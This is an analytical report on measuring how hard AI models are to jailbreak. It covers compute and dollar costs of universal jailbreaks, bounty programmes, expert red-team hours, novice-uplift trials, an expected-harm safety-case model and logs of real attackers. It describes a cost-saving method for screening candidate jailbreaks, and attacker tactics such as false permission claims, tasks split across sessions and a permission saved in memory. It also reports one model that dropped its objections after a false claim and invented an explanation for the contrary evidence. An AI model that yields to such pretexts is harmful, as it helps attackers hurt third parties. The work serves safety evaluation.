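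They ran each attack for up to ten rounds and plotted a risk-compute curve. Its horizontal axis is the average computation spent per request, and its vertical axis is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far. They summarized each curve by the computation at which success first reaches 50%, or infinity if it never does.

The next table gives this number, in TFLOPs, for Tulu 3 8B, an open model available at each stage of its training.

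| Stage of training | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any safety training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After training on example answers | Never reached 50% | Never reached 50% | 52 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning (final model) | 504 | 72 | 26 |

On the final model, the gradient-based attack needed about 20 times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half the requests. The ASRs after ten rounds, 54% and 90%, barely reflect the size of this gap. The last two stages of training also reduced the computation needed to attack the model, so a developer who measures safety only after the first stage could overestimate the final model's safety.

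In the Qwen2.5 family, the gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation against the model with 7 billion parameters as against the one with half a billion. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to fool. Ehghaghi and colleagues take the 20-fold increase as evidence that larger models resist such attacks better, but much of it may come from model size alone. The attack's ASR did fall from 99% to 73%, which suggests that the larger model is somewhat harder to fool. For templates, the computation needed rose less than threefold and the ASR hardly changed.

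The computation needed also varied by kind of harm. On one model with extra safety training, templates took about five times as much computation to get harassment as to get help with computer intrusion. A single average would hide that computer intrusion, the more dangerous of the two, took less.

All these amounts are small in practice. Attacking 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card with the gradient-based method and an hour or less with the others. Even the slowest attack needed no more than three minutes of computing per request, which RAND's amateur with $1,000 could easily afford. Most people can't use it because they lack a copy of the model or don't know how to run the attack. An attacker can develop the text on a small open model and send it to a different one, but when Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, it worked on only 15% of requests, and more computation didn't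 help.

The idea of limiting an attack's computation is slightly older. In 2024 Valentyn Boreiko and colleagues proposed a "realistic threat model" for jailbreaks that capped both an attack's total computation and how far its wording could stray from ordinary text. The cap on wording stood in for a simple filter against gibberish, which gradient-based attacks tend to produce.

He and colleagues object that counting an attack's total operations adds together resources an attacker can't exchange for each other. Two attacks might use the same amount of computation, but one runs on the attacker's own machine while the other makes a hundred suspicious calls to a company that bans users. They add that outsiders generally don't know how much computation a closed model uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that operations convert to energy, time or dollars at a fixed rate on given hardware, and that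 counting them allows comparisons between attacks with nothing else in common.

The right measure depends on the attacker. Computation is a sensible measure for someone who has downloaded the model, because they pay for every operation and can't be banned. Someone using a chat window pays for the target's computation only through the price of the service, and may run out of accounts before computation limits them. If a test covers both attackers, it is safest to record queries, computation and money separately, just as the five Common Criteria scores are more useful than their sum.

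### The price of a universal jailbreak

Money is the most convenient unit to compare with an attacker's means or the profit from a crime. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, used it in the AI Security Leaderboard, a public ranking of models' safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) estimated the price of a universal jailbreak for four leading models in June and July 2026. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

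Timm and colleagues started from 67 techniques found in research papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. Each attack combines a core strategy, which carries the harmful request, with optional additions such as disguised text or a follow-up message. From over 100 million valid combinations, they drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500, choosing additions that tend to work in practice.

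Trying all 1,500 on every request would have cost too much, so they eliminated weak candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each candidate on 8 requests and kept it if at least 4 succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining candidates on all 72 requests, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal.

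An attacker can save money by screening candidate jailbreaks before testing them in full. Suppose the attacker has 100 candidates and each try costs $0.05. Timm and colleagues calculate that it takes 103 tries to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. That many tries can distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one, with a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak at the lower rate and a 20% chance of missing one at the higher. Without screening, testing every candidate in full would cost 100 × 103 × $0.05 = $515.

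Now suppose the attacker first tries each candidate 8 times and makes the remaining 95 tries only for the 5% that pass. This averages 12.75 tries per candidate and costs about $64 in total, one-eighth of the original price. The screen also rejects few effective jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least 4 times out of 8, while one that works 20% of the time has a 6% chance.

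The attacker can also stop at the first jailbreak that works. The full formula for the expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R,

where

- c is the average price of a try.
- s is the share of candidates that pass the screen.
- n is the number of candidates.
- W is the expected number of candidates that would pass both the screen and the full test.
- R is a correction for near-duplicates.

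If four of the 100 candidates are certain to pass both tests, n / W is 25. Without the correction, the price is then $0.05 × 12.75 × 25, or about $16.

The correction R uses the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the actual ones. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share, divided by the number of techniques that appear in either. Techniques common to every candidate don't count. If each pair of the four working jailbreaks has an overlap of one half, their effective number is

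4² / (4 + 12 × ½) = 1.6,

where 12 is the number of ordered pairs. R is 4 / 1.6 = 2.5, which raises the price from $16 to $40.

This correction probably does not belong in the price. An attacker who draws candidates at random from this pool will on average need the same number of draws whether the four that work are variants of one idea or four different ideas. The overlap still matters because, if all four rely on the same trick, an attacker whose own collection lacks it may find nothing, and the company can probably block all four at once. Reporting the effective number of jailbreaks next to an uncorrected price may therefore be more informative.

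### What the leaderboard found

The headline prices are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random candidates by the number of universal jailbreaks found, not by using this formula. The table compares these prices with the formula's results for individual domains.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among 500 expert candidates | Average price, random search | Formula's price by domain |
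|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | None found |

The ranking of the models is fairly convincing because it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings one at a time. The prices did change. Without screening, for example, the median price across domains rose from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini.

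The individual dollar amounts are less reliable. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". But the technical report counts any jailbreak that works in at least one of the five domains, says that most of those from random search worked in only one, and lists none for biology. The post also calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, with an average price of $24, while the formula gives $206, the highest price among the four domains in which Grok failed. Near-duplicates may explain part of the difference, but the two prices would give a company opposite answers about which domain to fix first.

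Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They derive it much as Kaur derives a limit for a model that passes all 520 requests on a list. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, then probably fewer than 0.3% of all candidates work (at 95% confidence), so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing one candidate gives the bound.

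Yet the report gives the same $14,200 bound for every model and domain without a jailbreak, although the formula depends on each model's price per try. The bound is also the same for an attacker who skips the screening, although by the formula that attacker should pay about 13 times as much when almost nothing passes the screen. The figure looks more like a common cap than a separate estimate for each model, so we can't use it to tell whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. Even a correct bound would apply only to random search through this pool.

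The judge may also have affected the results. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and found that it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on every request would score 76% on average, barely above the 75% needed. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and not count. The miss rate must vary somewhat, because the expert's candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks against the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weak evidence that those models are safe in biology.

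This problem probably doesn't explain the result for the two strongest models. When people read 200 responses from slightly older Claude and GPT models, they found no real successes that the judge had missed.

All four models have since had successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models but reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not what a break costs. In November 2026, the chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, and the chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons. There is no reliable way to convert these figures into the cost of a universal jailbreak.

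### What the price leaves out

The $58 covers only the model's usage charges, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, collection of techniques and way of recognising a good answer. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures show which models are harder to break, but not how much it would cost to break them.

The price is also based on an attacker who has the tools but not the expertise to use them well. Of the expert's 500 candidates, 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Someone with that expert's knowledge would need on average one or two candidates for Grok and about two for Gemini, while a random search needs 16 and 56. Few real attackers are likely to own a professional toolkit and pick from it at random. An amateur without the toolkit may have to pay much more than $58, and a skilled criminal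 may pay much less.

The same search looks less practical when measured in queries. In the first stage alone, Timm and colleagues sent 40 harmful requests with each random candidate, or 40,000 to each model. That is more than 600 requests for every universal jailbreak they found against Grok and more than 2,200 for every one against Gemini. An attacker interested in a single domain could send fewer, but a provider that watches for misuse has many chances to notice. The formula also leaves out the price of replacing banned accounts. A ban would probably stop a novice with one account long before the $58 was spent.

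Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, because a separate search against each target would have been too expensive at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission matters most for the two models with no known jailbreak, since many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. In June 2026, a month before FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that even the best-tested models remain breakable under sustained automated pressure. A group with $1 million could afford both approaches.

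The random draw makes the sample representative of FAR.AI's pool but not of what attackers do. The pool consists largely of published techniques that the team could turn into general templates, so it is partly a convenience sample. Giving each core strategy an equal share is a neutral choice, but real attackers presumably favor the few that are popular at the time. The true price is lower than the estimate if those strategies work better than average, and higher if providers have already blocked them.

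The pool is better suited to FAR.AI's other purpose, setting a minimum standard. If a model fails against public techniques that competitors already block, its developer has clearly done too little, whatever the exact price of the attack.

### Finding a jailbreak and copying one

All these measures describe what it takes to find a jailbreak, but only one person has to find it. A thousand people who split the cost of a $14,200 jailbreak would pay $14.20 each, and if the finder posts it for free, everyone else pays only for their queries. A well-funded group, or a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge, can therefore make a jailbreak available to people who could never have found it. Making jailbreaks harder to find still helps, because fewer people will search and they will take longer, but it doesn't protect against novices once someone has found and shared one.

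How long the copies keep working depends on the company. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public techniques they collected because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording, but providers don't always do this. Another FAR.AI study, *Security Stress Test* (2026), found in May that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone who had seen that jailbreak could use it on the new model without spending anything to find another.

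Ferreira reports that the Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating scale for jailbreaks grades how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. A test set can account for this too if the tester first tries the jailbreaks already in circulation, word for word, and treats finding them as free for the simulated attacker. The tester then needs to estimate the cost of searching for new ones only if the model withstands the old ones. The tester could also repeat the run every few weeks after a new jailbreak appears in public and record when it stops working, because until then a novice needs only a single query to use it.

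## Human testers as stand-ins for attackers

Testers can buy queries and computing power in any amount, but they have no good way to simulate skill and patience. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, attacks that an experienced red-teamer assembled worked far more often than random combinations of the same techniques. Companies and governments therefore pay people to play the attacker, and the terms of the job determine which attackers these people resemble.

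### Hiring a red team

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) is by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. It recommends a red team more capable than the attackers it represents, so that the team's results put an upper limit on what those attackers could do.

Clymer and colleagues would recruit contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and add a public competition for variety. Contractors would earn a wage plus a bonus for success, and the company would drop those who did much worse than the others. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, because a shareholder has a reason to let the model pass. Testers could use anything an attacker could, including other AI models and a cash budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets. Like NIST, Clymer and colleagues want testers to know at least as much about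 the system as an attacker would.

Account bans are awkward to test because testers who keep losing accounts have little time left to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their score so that they still have a reason to avoid detection.

The company must also decide how much feedback to give. A real attacker who gets an answer about a dangerous chemical can't easily tell whether it is correct. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle this:

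- Testers don't know the right answer and lose points for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic option.
- Testers don't know the right answer but can submit without penalty, perhaps once every five minutes. Clymer and colleagues choose this option.
- Testers know the right answer in advance and have to get the model to produce it. This is the easiest for them.

A team hired on these terms suits finding an upper limit, but it would be a poor guide to how well a typical attacker does, because the company has removed the testers who struggled.

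### Anthropic's bounty programmes

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic recruited people to attack an early version of the filters that guard its models. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The last criterion would presumably exclude most real attackers. About 183 people took an active part.

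Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer them. They knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could revise a submission once after learning which of their answers had passed.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active person. Anthropic paid them $95,000, an average of about $20 an hour, but payment depended on results and was spread very unevenly.

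None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained one that answered more than six questions at that standard. When the answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no jailbreak answered more than five.

This was a strong result for the filters, but they also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used them in a real product. The best reports also succeeded mainly by exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded questions until they were almost innocent, and others asked for very long answers that earned points through volume. The prize gave participants a reason to do this that someone seeking a weapon would not have.

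One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, which worked because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had detected harm. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a failure of the filters, but an attacker could have used it.

Anthropic then opened a test to the public in February 2025. According to its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The same number of people passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out everyone who failed it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, so the money may have helped as well as the extra time.

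Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because the company did not update its filters during the week. The two exercises involved similar amounts of work and produced only one universal jailbreak between them, so it is hard to tell whether the feedback, the different questions or luck explains the difference in results.

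*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later programmes, which offered maximum payments of $25,000 to $35,000. It defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as a single attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The last column of the table shows how many attacks got answers to all eight.

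| Filter system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

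The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, down from 44%. The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weak. If it were no harder to break than the system above it in the table, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the oldest system, the chance would still be about 12%. These calculations treat queries as independent, but one person's queries resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

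Anthropic also changed the terms between programmes. For the last two systems, it gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for attacks that got every question answered and less for partial ones. Testers may therefore have spent less time on attacks that would get six questions out of eight answered.

The person who found the one vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours. But all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours, so an attacker picked at random from this group would probably need far more than 30. Because there was only one discovery, 1,736 hours is a very rough estimate of the average time needed to find a vulnerability. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to a large group of attackers who share what they find.

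Participants also sent about 114 queries an hour, which suggests that many of them used automated tools and, unlike real attackers, didn't have to worry about bans.

### Expert hours

People outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. Cunningham and colleagues describe these people as experts who needed substantial effort and automated tools. So the bounty hunters sent over half a million queries and still missed something that better attackers could find.

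The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives figures for such experts on two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model and over 7 hours to break the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. These times don't leave out people who failed, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

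However, the two times measure different activities. The expert broke the earlier model with an existing public jailbreak but had to invent a new one for the later model.

The increase also doesn't apply to all models or kinds of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at the institute, described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. He attributed the increase mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

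In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with malicious requests about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that developing a universal jailbreak took six hours. This suggests that strong protection now extends beyond biology, although one model is weak evidence. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

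Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", partly because his own team keeps improving. If a more practised team needs the same seven hours as before, the model has become harder to break, but the figure doesn't show it. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack but gives no estimate, so anyone using expert hours in a novice's profile has to guess the conversion.

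### What novices do with the answers

Bounty hunters finish their task when the model answers, but a novice who wants to cause harm still has to carry out the instructions. Studies of novices measure how much the answers help with that.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

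All participants could use the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps novices who don't have to get past those classifiers.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40% and 19%. At the lower rates they observed, the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit, and it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

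Other results point to a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the study tracked. The researchers chose both analyses after the main result turned out to be uninformative, which makes them weaker evidence than a planned test.

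The AI models were most useful for step-by-step procedures. They often made mistakes when participants needed specific DNA sequences and materials, and participants with AI requested the right materials about as often as those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI made a much bigger difference in a study where people only had to write instructions. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who used only the internet. A safety test that grades written answers could therefore greatly overstate what a novice would achieve in a laboratory. The institute also reports that, in its own laboratory studies, novices who used AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relation for the one task they could analyse.

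The choice of novices matters too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* describes a study with two groups, both new to biology. In one, 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. The other had 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python, most of whom did a single computer-based task. The second group is more like a capable attacker working in an unfamiliar field than a beginner.

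Trial participants also differ from attackers in ways that are hard to fix. Those in Boston could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had less reason to persist than an attacker would. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to set up. The trial also used the best AI models of mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

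### Simulated testers

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to imitate them. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people and had it rewrite harmful requests as those people might. The personas included expert red-teamers, such as a political strategist, and ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers tested rewritten versions of up to 150 HarmBench requests on six models.

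Personas could raise the attack success rate above that of an existing automated method without making the prompts less varied. The size of the gain depended on the persona and how the program used it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such personas only approximate real human perspectives. They also built a version in which people write their own personas and edit the results. The eleven practitioners who tried it were more reluctant to make a request more harmful when the persona was written in the first person, an inhibition that a real attacker is unlikely to share.

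Personas don't reproduce attackers' limits, which matter most in a test based on attackers' resources. A simulated yoga instructor has all of GPT-4o's knowledge, never gets bored and has nothing to fear from a ban. The persona's description changes the tone of a request and the excuse for making it, but not how long the attacker will persist or what they can learn from a refusal. When the program invents its own personas, it also keeps those that best suit each request, regardless of how common such people are among attackers. Personas are therefore useful for varying prompts, but they can't replace a sample of people.

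### From testers' hours to expected harm

A company that knows its model withstood an expert for seven hours still has to decide whether that is long enough. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to answer this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their method as one possible way to use test results in release decisions.

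The attacker in their example is a novice, whom they define as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. This novice can have up to three times as much money as RAND's lone professional. Only attempts that take more than two weeks count.

The test has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need at each stage of the plan. They keep it from the people who build the safeguards.
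2. Each tester tries to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, including any identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a tester would have lost four accounts and each takes two days to replace, the company adds eight days to that tester's time.
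4. The company combines the curves and extends them to longer periods than the testers worked.

The results then go into a model of expected harm, which uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the average damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how attackers are distributed by the time t they are willing to spend.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after time t with no AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one.
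- Q is the number of harmful requests per day that a novice makes to an unprotected assistant.
- E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

The expected harm per year without the assistant, and with the protected assistant, is

R_none = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

The uplift, meaning the harm that the assistant adds, is

U = R_post − R_none.

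The testers' results come in through the formula

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, an attacker makes r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer. Only E(r) comes from the red team. The other quantities are expert estimates, some informed by tests of what the model can do.

The published equation for R_none contains p_pre where it should have p_none, so anyone who copies it will get a meaningless result. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none for this case.

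### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose the safeguards double the time everything takes, so an attacker spends half their time evading them. Someone willing to spend 60 days would then get only as far as they would have in 30 days with an unprotected assistant.

| Days the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without safeguards | Equivalent days with safeguards | Chance of success with safeguards |
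|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 1% | 10 | 0% |
| 60 | 25% | 4% | 30 | 2% |
| 200 | 5% | 10% | 100 | 6% |

Without safeguards, the average chance of success is

0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.2%.

With safeguards, it is

0.70 × 0% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.8%.

To find the uplift, we also need the chances of success with no AI assistant. If these are 0%, 1% and 4% for the three groups, the average is 0.45%. The unprotected assistant then adds 1.75 percentage points and the protected one adds 0.35. With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, protecting the assistant reduces the expected harm it adds from $175 million to $35 million a year.

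With the misprinted equation, R_none would use the 2.2% figure. The protected assistant would then seem to prevent $140 million of harm a year.

The correct equations can also give a negative result. If the safeguards made everything take ten times as long, the average chance of success would be 0.05%, below the 0.45% for attackers with no AI. This happens because attackers in the model keep making the same requests however long it takes. A sensible attacker would give up on the assistant and work without it, so it would be safer to use the higher of p_post and p_none.

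### How well the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a company can make all of them conservative. This is much easier for some assumptions than for others.

Their safety case requires testers to be more competent, on average, than individual novices. That seems realistic for skilled contractors, particularly if they get feedback that an attacker would lack. Matching an attacker's persistence is harder. Active participants in Anthropic's first programme averaged 26 hours, while the most patient attackers in the example spend 200 days. The company has to extend the testers' curves far beyond what it has observed. The result depends heavily on this part of the curve, because the 200-day group makes up only 5% of attackers but accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 percentage points.

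If attackers need only half as long as the testers to evade the safeguards, the average chance of success rises from 0.8% to about 1.3%, assuming straight lines between the chances given in the example. The average also depends on when attackers lose time. If an attacker needs 20 days to find a universal jailbreak and loses no time after that, the average is about 1.1%. The 20-day group achieves nothing, but the 200-day group still has 180 useful days and is hardly affected.

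The model also treats attempts as independent. Calculating expected harm doesn't require this, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are related. But each attacker's chance of success has to include the chance that somebody else publishes a jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak becomes public and the company fails to block it, the average returns to 2.2%, and many attackers benefit at the same time.

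Clymer and colleagues deal with this by continuing the tests after release and committing the company to fix any serious problem within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A fix within a month would have been soon enough. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. Clymer and colleagues also say the approach would not work well for harms that an attacker can cause within a few days or with a few requests.

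Time is the only burden on attackers that the model includes. It leaves out the fear of arrest, which may deter many people who would otherwise have the patience, so it could overstate the risk. It also leaves out some of the damage that jailbreaks do to the answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions and found that the AI's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The grader in the safety case would notice missing detail, but novices may not notice errors and could lose weeks acting on a wrong answer.

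Money can give attackers an advantage over the testers, since an attacker with $30,000 could buy a jailbreak or pay for expert help. Giving the testers a similar budget partly corrects for this, although they can't hire criminals. The model doesn't cover attackers with more money or training. The safety case assumes that the assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices, and a company would need separate evidence that the assistant gives little help to a skilled criminal or a well-funded group.

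## Weighting test cases by recorded attacks and by harm

To estimate expected harm, a company needs to know how many people attack its model and which methods they use. Clymer and colleagues leave these estimates to expert judgement. Records of real attacks could improve on that, and they became much more detailed in 2026, partly because AI coding tools store prompts on users' own machines.

### What recorded attackers did

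*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes about a dozen operations, most of them apparently criminal. Talos found prompt logs and other files that the attackers had exposed online by mistake.

Talos found that attackers usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the target, while others said the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty programme. Some split a risky task across several sessions, and one saved a standing permission in the model's memory to avoid having to persuade it each time. Talos found no elaborate disguises such as encoded text.

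A single false claim could be enough to make an AI drop its objections. When the operator of a mass-mailing scheme asked whether it was legal, the AI called the plan close to phishing. The operator then falsely claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's website. The AI stopped objecting and made up an explanation for the evidence against the claim.

Safeguards sometimes engaged but often made little difference. One model helped build a tool for flooding websites with traffic and began to resist only later, when the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another attacker argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to one without safeguards, which did the work. A test that stops at the first refusal would count both attackers as having failed.

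Skill made a big difference to what these people achieved. According to Talos, novices produced tools that technically worked but that they could hardly improve or repair, while experts built systems that found one unknown software flaw after another.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that some of the attackers seemed to use stolen company accounts instead of paying for AI themselves. A tester who limits a simulated criminal to $10,000 of queries may therefore set the limit too low, since a real criminal could use an account that someone else pays for.

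State-linked groups use simple pretexts too. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes groups linked to China and North Korea that began their searches for software flaws by giving the model a false expert role, such as senior security auditor. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* covers more than 1,000 recovered sessions in which an attacker's prompts looked like authorised security testing.

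There is at least one exception. daily.dev's *Cyberattack on Mexico's Government Agencies Highlight AI Threat*, a short summary of a news article, reports that a small group used a jailbreak of about 1,000 lines on Claude and ChatGPT. The jailbreak worked within 40 minutes, and the group then broke into at least nine government agencies.

Much recorded misuse involves no jailbreak. Google Threat Intelligence Group says attackers most often use AI as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as law firms and mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages. A test set of only disguised harmful requests omits this kind of misuse.

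### Why these records can't supply the weights

The main problem is that investigators find only some attackers. Talos found people who left their files exposed, and investigators discovered the Mexican attack through unsecured chat transcripts. AI companies choose which cases to publish from those their own systems or analysts catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

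A company's attack records probably underrepresent skilled attackers. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, while more capable ones phrase their requests as legitimate work. The records will tend to contain too many blunt requests unless the company's investigators are equally good at spotting the careful ones.

The records also depend on the safeguards in place at the time. If a false claim of permission gets past them, even an expert has no reason to try anything harder. Talos's logs lack sophisticated jailbreaks, but we can't infer from this what the same people would do against a model that ignores such claims.

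Most of the evidence concerns cybercrime, and Talos's logs come mainly from coding tools. Anthropic also covers other harms, including weapons and biology. In several of its weapons cases, the users already had the relevant expertise and hid their aims by splitting the work across sessions, but we can't tell from a handful of selected cases how common this is.

Talos does not say how many attackers used each method, so its findings can't be turned into percentages. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest published count. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because there was enough detail about what the users had done. Of these accounts, 67% used Claude to develop malware, and 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network.

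These figures could help a tester decide how many test requests should concern malware. They can't show how many should use false claims, public templates or automated search, because Guru and colleagues recorded what people wanted from the model, not how they got past its safeguards. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the data help with D, the distribution of goals, but not with C, the conditions of the attack.

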